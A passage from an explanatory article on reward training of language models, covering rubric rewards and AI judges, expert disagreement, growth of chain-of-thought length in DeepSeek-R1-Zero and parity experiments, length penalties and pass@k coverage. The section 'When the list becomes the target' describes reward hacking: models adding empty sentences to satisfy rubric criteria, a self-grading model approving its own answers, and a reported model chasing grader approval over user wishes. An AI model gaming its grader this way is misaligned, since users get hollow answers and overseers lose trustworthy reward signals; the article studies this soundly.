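where F is the chance that a single verdict would wrongly pass the whole answer. The squared term is the undeserved credit, and the second term is a limit on the remaining noise. With five requirements, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, an answer that meets only one of them gives 0.12 on the left. The checklist is then the safer choice even if single verdicts wrongly pass just 12% of such answers. For an answer that meets four of the five, the left side is 0.60, so the checklist is sure to help only if single verdicts would wrongly pass at least 60% of them. Checklists are therefore most useful early on, when most answers are poor, and least useful for telling a nearly complete answer from a complete one.

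### Criteria that nobody wrote down

By mid-2026, rubric training had become a field of its own. The survey by Chen, Han and colleagues says developers use rubrics to grade finished answers and intermediate steps, to choose pairs of answers for preference training, and to select examples for supervised fine-tuning. Some rubrics draw on professional standards, such as legal statutes or financial guidelines. In the newest systems, the model being trained helps write and revise the criteria. The survey reports that checklists have consistently outperformed reward models that give only a single score, but it lists the reliability of automatically written rubrics first among the open problems.

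A rubric gives no weight to criteria it leaves out. If it never mentions clarity, the model loses no reward by becoming harder to read. Using the same rubric for every prompt leaves out even more. Gunjal and colleagues tested four general criteria: correctness, completeness, concision and practical usefulness. These did worse than rubrics written for each prompt because they missed what each question specifically required.

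Writing the rubric from a good reference answer helps, but the rubric can inherit the limits of its sources. The bicarbonate rubric lists a dose of about 150 mEq as essential, so a doctor who argued for a somewhat different dose could lose the most valuable point. One of the published science rubrics gives a high weight to explaining "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers" that the rubric-writing model copied from the question.

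Pitfalls are even harder to write, because the author has to predict how the model will fail. The HealthBench score stayed at 37.2% without them, and Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the automatically generated pitfalls were too vague to penalise real mistakes. Their wording may also have confused the judge. The original pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric begins "Does not mention the risks", so a judge asked whether an answer meets it might say yes when the answer leaves the risks out.

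A better way to find missing criteria is to look at what models write. Chen, Han and colleagues describe some rubrics that developers build from past failures and others that they build by asking what makes one of two answers better. Both approaches can catch problems that nobody anticipated, but only after a model has produced them and a person or another model has noticed.

### When experts disagree

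A rubric is meant to record expert opinion, but experts may disagree. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, studied this with proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three proposals for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers for each question. One researcher's preferences matched another's only 53% of the time, about as often as they would by chance.

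The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues recorded the conversations and sorted the disagreements by cause. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know of relevant earlier work, which are disputes a conversation can settle. But 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and 21% from weighing a proposal's novelty, practicality or significance differently.

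Fixed weights would settle that last group of disputes, but only by adopting one side's priorities. Disagreements about what will work are harder for a rubric to handle, because a criterion such as "proposes a method likely to succeed" requires the judge to make the same uncertain forecast.

Baig and colleagues dealt with the disagreement by keeping only the clearest judgements. Discussion alone wasn't enough, since agreement between separate pairs of researchers was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% among judgements that researchers reported being strongly confident in after the discussion. The team then required the two proposals' scores to differ by at least two points, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 comparisons, on which they estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. Developers could filter training data in the same way, but the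 reward would then provide the least guidance on contested cases, where it is most needed.

The 77% figure is approximate. In many comparisons, no second researcher had scored both proposals, so the team combined scores from different people. In the 50 comparisons where a single researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

### Judges that miss the point

The best AI judge that Baig and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices in 60% of the 92 comparisons, and the weakest matched them in about 41%. Most models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of agents. With so few comparisons, each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the ranking is unreliable. Still, no model came close to the 77% estimated for people.

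Some of the mistakes had nothing to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability of preferring one of them by up to 25 percentage points. The models also cared too much about whether a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. The rubric given to both the human scorers and the models included an instruction not to focus on this, but the models didn't reliably follow it. When two proposals came from the same question, the models based 42% of their explanations on that question. Hiding the question raised accuracy on those comparisons by 17 points, though there were only 18 of them.

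Fable 5 did better on the 74 comparisons between proposals from different questions, matching the researchers in 69% of them. It also improved with more reasoning, from 48% at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest, and was the only model to do so in both formats tested. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough time to form a considered opinion. The commenter estimated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and said that Fable 5 wrote relatively little and couldn't search the web. The results may therefore understate what careful human or AI judges could do.

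Judging proposals on paper is also harder than learning from results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design a series of experiments on eight AI research problems, while a separate program ran them and reported the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's score with less than half the computation. That estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from slightly less computation than the expert used to less than a quarter of it. The model saw the result of each experiment and corrected its expectations, whereas a judge of proposals has to predict the results. Grading a medical answer against a list of known facts is more like routine checking than either task, which may be why rubrics work well there.

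Style can also mislead a judge, and some AI judges favour neatly structured lists. Specific criteria help by directing the judge's attention to content. When Gunjal and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge, the models trained with it scored 22.0% when it gave only an overall rating and 26.7% when it used a rubric. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the scores were 25.3% and 27.9%. Rubrics therefore helped more with the weaker judge, but not uniformly, since the gain with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge was only 0.1 points. Developers can also easily guard against the crudest errors by showing a judge each pair of answers in both orders, or by having it examine one criterion at a time.

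### When the list becomes the target

Even a good rubric and a competent judge can become unreliable once a model is trained to satisfy them. Suppose one criterion is that an answer should mention the risks of a treatment. A useful answer explains which risks apply to this patient and what to do about them. But "As with any treatment, there are risks" may also satisfy the judge, and a model that discovers this can add the sentence to every answer. Mentioning risks is then no longer a fair sign of a careful answer, as it was before training, because the model has learned to meet the criterion.

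Dash and colleagues observed an extreme case, in which a model that graded itself learned to approve its own answers more readily. Using a separate judge prevents this, but the model can still learn which answers the judge overrates. As with a reward model, the judge's accuracy on a fixed set of test answers doesn't show whether this has happened.

Users may already see the effects. After OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) described the model as very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted. This is one writer's impression, and OpenAI's training could have produced such behaviour in other ways.

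Developers usually respond by repeatedly revising the rubric. They can read recent high-scoring answers, add criteria to catch the tricks they find, and drop criteria that every answer now meets, since these no longer help distinguish good answers from bad. Gunjal and colleagues also suggest changing the weights, emphasising essential facts first and giving style and safety more weight later. Letting the model revise its own criteria would save labour but bring back some of the risk of self-grading, because the model could learn to prefer criteria it already meets.

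None of these changes helps if developers still measure success with the reward. They need an assessment that the model hasn't trained against, such as new expert judgements or a different judge with different criteria. In the treatment example, a physician reading the answers without the rubric would quickly notice the same empty sentence about risks in every one.

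## How a model learns to reason at length

When developers reward a model for right answers to hard problems, it often starts to write longer solutions, even if the reward doesn't depend on length. The reasoning text before the answer, called a chain of thought, grows mainly because longer solutions to such problems are right more often, so the reward reinforces them more. In some training runs, though, part of the growth comes from a detail of the training formula that reduces the penalty for long wrong answers.

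### Why written steps help

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, because each one passes through the same stack of layers. A model that must give the product of 47 and 86 immediately has to do the whole calculation within that amount. If it first writes 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282, each step gets its own computation, and the model then only has to add the two results to get 4,042. The written steps also serve as memory, since the model can read 3,760 back instead of recalculating it.

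Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) review theoretical work on this advantage in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, has a fixed number of layers, which appears to limit what it can compute exactly on longer inputs. With a long enough chain of thought, it can do any calculation that a circuit of reasonable size could.

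Making many separate attempts at a problem is a poor substitute for reasoning at length, because one attempt can't build on another. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its first reasoning models, reports that GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems in the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, and that taking its most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem raised this only to 13.4%. DeepSeek-R1, which writes thousands of tokens of reasoning, solved 79.8% in single attempts. The two models also differ in their training, so the length of the reasoning doesn't account for the whole gap.

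### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero to see how well a base model could learn to reason from rewards alone. The company started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a network with 671 billion parameters, and skipped supervised fine-tuning. A short prompt required the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, but did not specify how to reason.

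The reward had two parts. An accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was correct, or whether a program passed its tests. A format reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning inside designated tags. Neither part depended on the length of the reasoning, the quality of its steps, or whether the model rechecked its work. DeepSeek used GRPO for the updates and avoided learned reward models because it feared the model would learn to exploit them.

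R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024 started at 15.6%. The January 2025 version of the paper gives a final score of 71.0%, and a later revision gives 77.9%. Both versions report 86.7% when only the most common of 64 answers to each problem is graded. The revision also reports results on MATH, a collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. The model soon reached 90% to 95% on the three easiest levels, while its score on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90% over the whole run.

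Over the same period, the model's solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. According to the revision, the length jumped when DeepSeek raised the maximum at step 8,200, so the old limit had probably been keeping solutions shorter.

The model also rechecked its work more often. DeepSeek counted ten words that suggest rechecking, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found they became five to seven times as common during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. The solutions also became several times longer, so these counts don't show that rechecking took up a larger share of the text.

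In the best-known example, an intermediate version of the model was partway through solving an equation with nested square roots when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the beginning. DeepSeek presented this as evidence that the model had learned to spend more time on a problem by reconsidering its first approach.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. It was also poor at following instructions, so DeepSeek built the public model, R1, in several stages. The revision gives scores after each one:

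| Model | AIME 2024 | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, rewards only | 77.9% | 46.6% |
| Base model fine-tuned on a few thousand long solutions | 59.0% | 71.7% |
| The same model after reward training on reasoning | 74.0% | 72.0% |
| Base model fine-tuned again, on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| Final R1, after reward training on many kinds of prompts | 79.8% | 83.3% |

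Most of the 800,000 examples were reasoning solutions that the partly trained model had written. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on them scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. The same base model scored only 47.0% when it was instead given more than 10,000 steps of reward training. A model can therefore learn to reason at length by imitating good solutions from a stronger model.

### Was the rechecking already there?

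Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested the base model that DeepSeek trained into R1-Zero. They gave it 500 MATH problems with DeepSeek's prompt. To detect self-reflection, they searched the solutions for phrases such as "double-check" and "think again", and had GPT-4o mini judge whether the model reconsidered its work in each one. The base model already did this fairly often, and some of its solutions contained "Aha" or "wait". R1-Zero did it more, so reward training seems to have strengthened an existing behavior.

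DeepSeek's revision supports this reading. In it, DeepSeek says the base model's training text included a lot of mathematical and programming material with worked reasoning. Some web pages in that text also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says it didn't include them on purpose.

To rule out copying from earlier reasoning models, DeepSeek also trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released before OpenAI's o1-preview came out. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. The improvement therefore didn't require text from earlier reasoning models. But human writing also contains examples of people rechecking their work, so the experiment doesn't show that the model learned to do this from reward training alone.

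Rechecking also doesn't guarantee a better answer. Liu and colleagues chose questions on which R1-Zero had reflected in at least one of eight attempts. They then collected 100 solutions to each question and compared those with and without reflection. For nearly half of the questions, the solutions with reflection were no more accurate. This comparison may underestimate the benefit, because a model may be more likely to recheck a solution that is already going wrong.

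### A task with short and long answers

Researchers can't easily trace why a model like R1-Zero starts writing longer solutions, because nobody knows how many long solutions its pretraining text contained. Tsilivis and colleagues built a small task in which they controlled that number. The input is a list of numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is their product. Computer scientists call this the parity problem, because the product depends only on whether the list has an even or odd number of −1s. Changing any one number reverses the answer, so knowing only part of the list gives no clue to the answer.

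The training text contained short answers, which gave only the product of a list of numbers, and long answers, which gave the running product after each number. For the list −1, +1, −1, −1, the short answer is −1 and the long answer is −1, −1, +1, −1. The researchers set the share of long answers, p, and trained small transformers from scratch to predict the next token.

With lists of 50 numbers, the models learned the long answers quickly, since each step only requires multiplying the last result by one more number. They didn't learn to give the product at once, even after millions of examples, so their short answers were guesses. They also wrote long answers as often as the training text did. When a program picked tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, the long answers were right and half of the short ones were right, for an accuracy of

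p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2

At p = 0.25 this is 62.5%. Developers often use greedy decoding instead, where the program always picks the most likely token. Accuracy then stayed at about 50% when p was below one third, and was close to perfect when p was well above it.

The threshold comes from the first two tokens. Suppose p is 0.25 and the list begins with +1. Every long answer also begins with +1, which accounts for 25% of all answers. Half of the short answers are +1 as well, which accounts for another 37.5%. The most likely first token is therefore +1, with a total probability of 62.5%. At the next position, the answers that stop make up 37.5 of those 62.5 points, and the answers that continue make up only 25. Greedy decoding stops there and gives the first number in the list as the answer, which is right half the time. It continues only if

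p > (1 − p)/2, which means p > 1/3

Below the threshold, the model has a reliable method, but greedy decoding never uses it. Likelihood training doesn't correct this, because the model's probabilities already match the text, as they did for "Canberra" and "Sydney".

### How rewards select long answers

STaR, the simplest form of reward training the team used, repeats rejection-sampling fine-tuning. In each round, the latest model generates many answers and trains only on the correct ones.

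Suppose the model writes 200 answers at p = 0.25. All 50 long answers are right, along with 75 of the 150 short ones. The long answers are now 50 out of 125, or 40%, and a model that trains on this collection will write long answers 40% of the time. In general, one round changes the long share from p to

p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p/(1 + p)

| Rounds completed | Share of long answers | Accuracy with random sampling | Accuracy with greedy decoding |
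|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 62.5% | 50% |
| 1 | 40% | 70% | 100% |
| 2 | 57% | 79% | 100% |
| 3 | 73% | 86% | 100% |

The ratio of long to short answers doubles in each round, from 1:3 to 2:3, 4:3 and 8:3. Even if only 1% of the answers were long at first, six rounds would be enough to pass the threshold of one third. Long answers earn more reward only because they are right more often.

More generally, if long answers are right with probability a and short ones with probability b, each round multiplies the ratio of long to short answers by a/b. Answers therefore lengthen fastest on problems where written steps help most, and hardly at all on problems the model can already answer directly. DeepSeek-R1 shows a similar pattern. On problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024, it used fewer than 7,000 reasoning tokens on the simpler ones and more than 18,000 on the hardest. For a question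 like 1 + 1, it tends to use fewer than 100.

In the experiments with 50 numbers and p = 0.25, reward training raised greedy accuracy from 50% to 100% with far fewer examples than pretraining used, and the answers grew from one token to 50. STaR, GRPO and a basic policy gradient method all produced this result, although STaR became unstable when sampling was very random and only the final answer was checked. Reward training could also fail if it started too early. The answers still became longer, but the model hadn't yet learned to do the steps reliably.

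Tsilivis and colleagues also prove a version of the result. The theorem covers a simpler model than a transformer, with a separate linear predictor for each position in the answer. It also assumes that the checker verifies every step. If p is below one third, next-token training produces a model whose greedy answers are no better than chance. Reward training then makes every greedy answer long and right, with high probability, after a number of rounds that grows only with

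log[(1 − p)/p]

The total training needed grows as a power of the list's length if long answers aren't exponentially rare. Learning parity from short answers alone is believed to take exponentially many examples.

The proof and the experiments assume that the training text already contains correct worked solutions and that short answers are pure guesses. In real text, some long solutions are wrong and short answers are often better than guesses, so the ratio a/b is smaller and selection works more slowly.

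The experiment also separates two benefits of written steps, extra computation and easier learning. A small transformer has enough computation to find the product of 50 numbers directly, but it needs the steps because the direct method is so hard to learn. With lists of 11 or 12 numbers, some models did eventually learn the direct method from next-token training alone.

### From parity to mathematics problems

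Tsilivis and colleagues found the same pattern when a network with 124 million parameters learned to multiply two five-digit numbers. A quarter of the examples showed the full working and the rest gave only the result. After pretraining, the network's greedy answers were almost always wrong, but GRPO quickly raised accuracy to nearly 100%. A ten-digit product guessed without the working is almost never right, so practically every rewarded answer contains the working.

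The network failed to learn the steps in all three runs when the numbers had seven digits and only 10% of the examples showed the working. Reward training then failed too, because there were no reliable long answers to reinforce.

The team also tested a pretrained model, Llama 3.2 3B, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They fine-tuned it on half of the problems but removed the worked solution from 95% of them. Accuracy improved with more fine-tuning, then levelled off below that of a copy trained with all the worked solutions. GRPO on the other half quickly closed the gap, and the answers became longer, although the reward gave small bonuses for using the right tags and none for length. This worked even from a checkpoint that had seen the examples only once.

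The model then beat the copy trained on every worked solution, and its answers kept getting longer. By the end, they no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples. Tsilivis and colleagues think that training with rewards first selected the long solutions from fine-tuning and later began to draw on others from pretraining. Their results on MATH were less clear. Models trained on fewer worked solutions improved more when trained with rewards, but the team started from instruction-tuned Llama models that had probably already been trained heavily on MATH.

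### Longer because of the formula

Part of the growth in length may have nothing to do with better reasoning. In the standard formula for GRPO, the software divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. An answer with advantage A and n tokens therefore gives each token a weight of A/n. Take the earlier group of eight answers, two of them right, and suppose that some answers have 100 tokens and others 1,000:

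| Answer | Weight per token at 100 tokens | Weight per token at 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right (advantage +1.73) | +0.0173 | +0.0017 |
| Wrong (advantage −0.58) | −0.0058 | −0.0006 |

Training favours short answers among the right ones, but it also pushes down short wrong answers ten times as hard per token as long ones, which makes long wrong answers relatively more likely. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) points out that the effect on wrong answers matters most on hard problems. A model gets most of these wrong at first, so training pushes it towards longer answers until it can solve the majority. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also attributes much of the bias towards length to wrong answers. Repeated fine-tuning on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than fine-tuning on right answers alone.

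Liu and colleagues corrected the formula by removing the division by length. They also removed the division by the spread of the rewards, which gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. They called the result Dr. GRPO and compared it with ordinary GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. With both methods, answers grew longer as the reward rose. After the reward began to level off, they kept growing only with ordinary GRPO. On mathematics tests, Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers, and accuracy was about the same.

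*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) also found the same performance trends with the corrected formula as with the original. The bias therefore seems to waste tokens but have little effect on accuracy.

Liu and colleagues found the same problem outside GRPO. All five of the popular open-source PPO programs they examined divided by the length of the answer, although the PPO formula doesn't. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every block of text has the same length and the division makes no difference.

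This bias is unlikely to be the whole reason that models write longer solutions. The parity models' answers grew with STaR and the basic policy gradient method too, and neither divides by length. Answers also grew at first under Dr. GRPO. For R1-Zero itself, Liu and colleagues measured average lengths on 500 MATH problems:

| Solutions | DeepSeek-V3-Base | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 621 characters | 4,965 characters |
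| Wrong | 1,039 characters | 8,206 characters |

Right and wrong solutions both became about eight times longer, but the bias from dividing by length alone would favour shorter right solutions. Wrong solutions were already longer in the base model, probably because harder problems need more work and lead to more mistakes. R1-Zero's training also may not have had the bias, since the GRPO formula in DeepSeek's paper doesn't divide by length.

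### Rewarding length directly

If better models write longer solutions, developers might hope to improve a model by rewarding it for writing more. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this in *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model*, using a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model that answers questions about images. Their ordinary reward gave 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for the right format. They added 0.001 points for every token, so 1,000 extra tokens earned as much as a correct answer.

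The answers became much longer, but accuracy hardly changed. When asked where a giraffe stood relative to a person, the model listed positions the giraffe wasn't in, such as above or below the person, and repeated itself until it reached the token limit. The extra reward had broken the link between length and correctness that selection depends on.

The team's other runs show that this task didn't need long answers. When they trained the same instruction-tuned model without the length reward, its answers became shorter and its reasoning trivial. It typically said it would measure the distance to each object, then named one. Its accuracy on a test of spatial questions still rose from 55.6% to 66.0%. A model trained from the base version wrote increasingly long answers and sometimes reconsidered them, but reached only 59.5%.

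Answers can also get longer without getting better, even when training doesn't directly reward length. Early in the R1 project, DeepSeek tried reward training on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Their answers became longer but more repetitive, and their AIME scores didn't meaningfully improve.

### Controlling length

Long reasoning takes time and costs money, so developers have reasons to limit it. The most direct method is a length penalty. Suppose it charges 0.02 points per 1,000 tokens, and the model can write either an 8,000-token solution or a 1,000-token one:

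| Problem | Chance of being right, long and short | Average reward, long | Average reward, short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 90% and 60% | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Easy | 98% and 97% | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The same penalty keeps the long solution where it helps and removes it where it adds little. But it can do harm on problems at the edge of the model's ability. If a long solution works only 10% of the time, its average reward is 0.10 − 0.16, or −0.06. An instant wrong answer scores about zero, so training would teach the model to give one instead of attempting the problem. Applying the penalty only to right answers avoids this, because the long solution's average reward is then 0.10 × (1 − 0.16), or 0.084.

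A length penalty also can't make a model use a shorter method it hasn't learned. Tsilivis and colleagues tested this by adding a third kind of answer to the parity text, which left out about half of the intermediate steps. The models learned these shortened answers later than the full ones, because each step required a bigger jump. Whether the penalty worked depended on how much pretraining the model had done before the penalty began.

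Another method is a hard limit on tokens. During training, this acts as a severe penalty, because an answer that runs out of space before giving a result earns no accuracy reward. During use, it can save money or ruin the answer, depending on how the model was trained. Liu and colleagues compared two 7-billion-parameter models on five mathematics tests. One was DeepSeek's Qwen model fine-tuned on R1's long solutions, and the other was their own, which they had trained with Dr. GRPO to answer within 3,000 tokens:

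| Model | Token limit | AIME 2024 | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on R1's solutions | 3,000 | 10.0% | 28.5% |
| Fine-tuned on R1's solutions | 8,000 | 33.3% | 54.7% |
| Trained with Dr. GRPO | 3,000 | 43.3% | 51.4% |

DeepSeek reports that the first model scored 55.5% on AIME 2024 with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. That figure averages many attempts, while Liu and colleagues used one greedy answer per problem, so the two aren't exactly comparable. Still, the model trained to be brief came close to the other model's average across five tests with well under half the token limit, and the model trained to write at length did badly when its answers were cut short.

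More reasoning isn't always better, even when there is room for it. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) found that R1 has a "sweet spot" for each mathematics problem, a range of reasoning lengths in which it is most accurate and beyond which its accuracy falls substantially. R1 often returns to framings of the problem it has already considered, which the team calls rumination. They found a similar sweet spot in two later reasoning models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

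The causation may partly run the other way, since a model that has made a mistake in its reasoning will often write more before it stops. Marjanović and colleagues found that enforcing a token budget on R1 significantly reduced the compute it used, with only a small loss of accuracy. This is consistent with the poor scores at 3,000 tokens, because a moderate limit removes mostly wasted text, while a tight one also cuts off useful work.

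Stating a length budget in the prompt worked less well, because R1 had trouble keeping to it. In a small trial, Marjanović and colleagues rewarded models for staying within such a budget and found a trade-off between doing so and answering correctly.

Some models also have effort settings, which let users choose how much the model reasons before it answers. Since the best length of reasoning for R1 differed from problem to problem, no single setting is likely to suit every task.

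## New abilities or better use of old ones

Reward training makes a model much more likely to solve a hard problem on the first attempt, but researchers disagree about whether the model has learned to solve new problems or has become more reliable at solving those it already solved occasionally. In most published experiments with right-or-wrong rewards, most of the improvement comes from greater reliability. Models can also learn to solve problems they had failed every time, but this usually takes partial credit, carefully chosen problems or some worked examples.

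### Scores over many attempts

Average accuracy can't separate the two explanations, because it rises in both cases. Researchers therefore give the model many attempts at each problem and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If a single attempt is right with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose one model is right 1% of the time on every problem. Another is right 90% of the time on 70% of the problems and never right on the rest. Their average scores are:

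| Attempts per problem | Right 1% of the time on everything | Right 90% of the time on 70% of problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 63% |
| 8 | 8% | 70% |
| 64 | 47% | 70% |
| 256 | 92% | 70% |

The second model is better for someone who wants a single answer, but the first solves more problems when each gets 120 attempts. If reward training turned the first model into the second, single-attempt accuracy would rise by 62 points, but the model would lose the ability to solve 30% of the problems. Researchers call the probability that the starting model already assigns to good answers its coverage. They use pass@k with a large k to estimate how many problems the model covers well enough to solve.

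In practice, they sample n answers to a problem, count the c right ones, and calculate the chance that a random choice of k answers would include at least one of these:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 right answers out of 256, the estimate of pass@128 is 75%.

### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions of the same models trained on rewards. The mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. Most of the trained versions had learned through GRPO with a reward for correct answers only. Each model had up to 1,024 attempts at each problem.

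The trained models led when given one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a test of quantitative reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The pattern was the same on tests of coding and on questions about images.

The team also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and tracked both scores:

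| Training step | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, single-attempt accuracy rose by another 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones, while the share of new problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell by more than 4 points. The training also left much of the base model's potential unused. At step 450, the trained model solved 28.3% of the new problems in one attempt, while the base model had solved 69.1% at least once in 256 attempts.

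Coverage didn't fall in every run. A run with another algorithm, Reinforce++, ended slightly above the base model on new problems, at 69.7%. On MATH problems, several algorithms raised pass@256 from 96.2% to about 97%. The claim that coverage barely grows therefore fits these runs better than the claim that it always shrinks.

With many attempts, the base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a sample of about 50 coding problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model had solved all but one of these. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so some successes could be lucky guesses. The researchers therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. The base model had written at least one sound solution to five of the six problems they could judge clearly, and the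 trained model had done so for four of six. The coding results are also unlikely to come from guessing, since a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by luck.

Whether training seems to have added a new ability depends on how many attempts the starting model gets. In a question-and-answer page for *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue's team discusses another team's model, which had solved four AIME problems that its starting model failed in 64 attempts. Yue's team found that the starting model could solve three of them within 1,024 attempts and the fourth after 5,120. The team also says it never claimed that reward training can't go beyond the starting model. If the chance of a right answer is one in 100,000, training might find it with millions of samples, but if the chance is one in ten billion, it almost certainly won't.

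Pass@k can detect new abilities. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on solutions from R1, a stronger model, and it scored well above the base model at every k. R1's solutions had taught it methods that rarely or never appeared in its own attempts.

### Longer training and harder problems

One reply is that these experiments trained on the wrong problems or stopped too soon. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, tested both possibilities with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. They sorted MATH problems by how often the model solved them and trained separate copies on the easy ones, the hard ones and the full set. After 512 steps, the pass@128 scores were:

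| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| Full set | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on hard problems preserved coverage better than training on easy ones, though it raised coverage by at most about one point. When the researchers extended the training on hard problems to 2,048 steps, the overall score fell, but the score on problems the starting model had never solved rose steadily. The model was learning to solve some new problems while losing the ability to solve easier ones, so the new successes did not show in the average.

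Some of that rise could be luck, because a model that fails a problem in one set of attempts may solve it in the next without any training. But luck can't easily explain why the score kept rising, or why training on the full set helped much less.

Nguyen and colleagues use this trade-off to explain why results differ between studies. Longer training can raise coverage on an unfamiliar task because the model has little existing ability to lose. Ordinary mathematics tests include many problems the model can already solve, so the losses can outweigh the gains.

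Other researchers chose tasks that the starting model couldn't do at all. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that training first with partial credit and then with right-or-wrong rewards led to a sudden jump from failure to mastery on families of programming problems where every sampled attempt had failed. The new strategies carried over to some variations and combinations of the training problems, but not to problems that needed a different kind of approach. In easier settings, training mainly strengthened existing skills.

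Results on combining skills are mixed. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on each of two mathematical skills after reward training, but mostly failed on problems that needed both. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) reported better results with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models handled more numbers than they had trained on and wrote expressions with structures absent from training.

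*Select and Improve* (2026) suggests that one reason for the difference is that reward training can extend a habit of combining steps but can't start one. Its models had to solve chains of small algebra problems, using each result in the next problem. When the earlier fine-tuning included two-part chains, reward training brought large gains on chains of three to five parts. It brought no gains when the fine-tuning data had no chains, even though the model could do each part separately.

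A few outside examples can help a model solve problems it otherwise couldn't. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models 256 attempts at each problem to find the limits of their ability. They then chose ten problems that a model solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it hadn't solved at all. They trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to these 20 problems, then used GRPO on a wider set, and repeated the whole cycle three times. Across five models and three mathematics tests, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5. The teacher's solutions gave the model new information, so the gain didn't come from rewards alone.

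### Sparse and dense rewards

A sparse reward gives credit only for complete success, while a dense reward also gives credit for progress. The difference matters most when a solution needs several unlikely steps. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time, it will complete all ten about once in ten billion attempts, so a sparse reward would almost never give it anything to learn from. If each correct step is rewarded, one attempt in ten gets credit for the first step. Training can make that step common, then do the same for the next.

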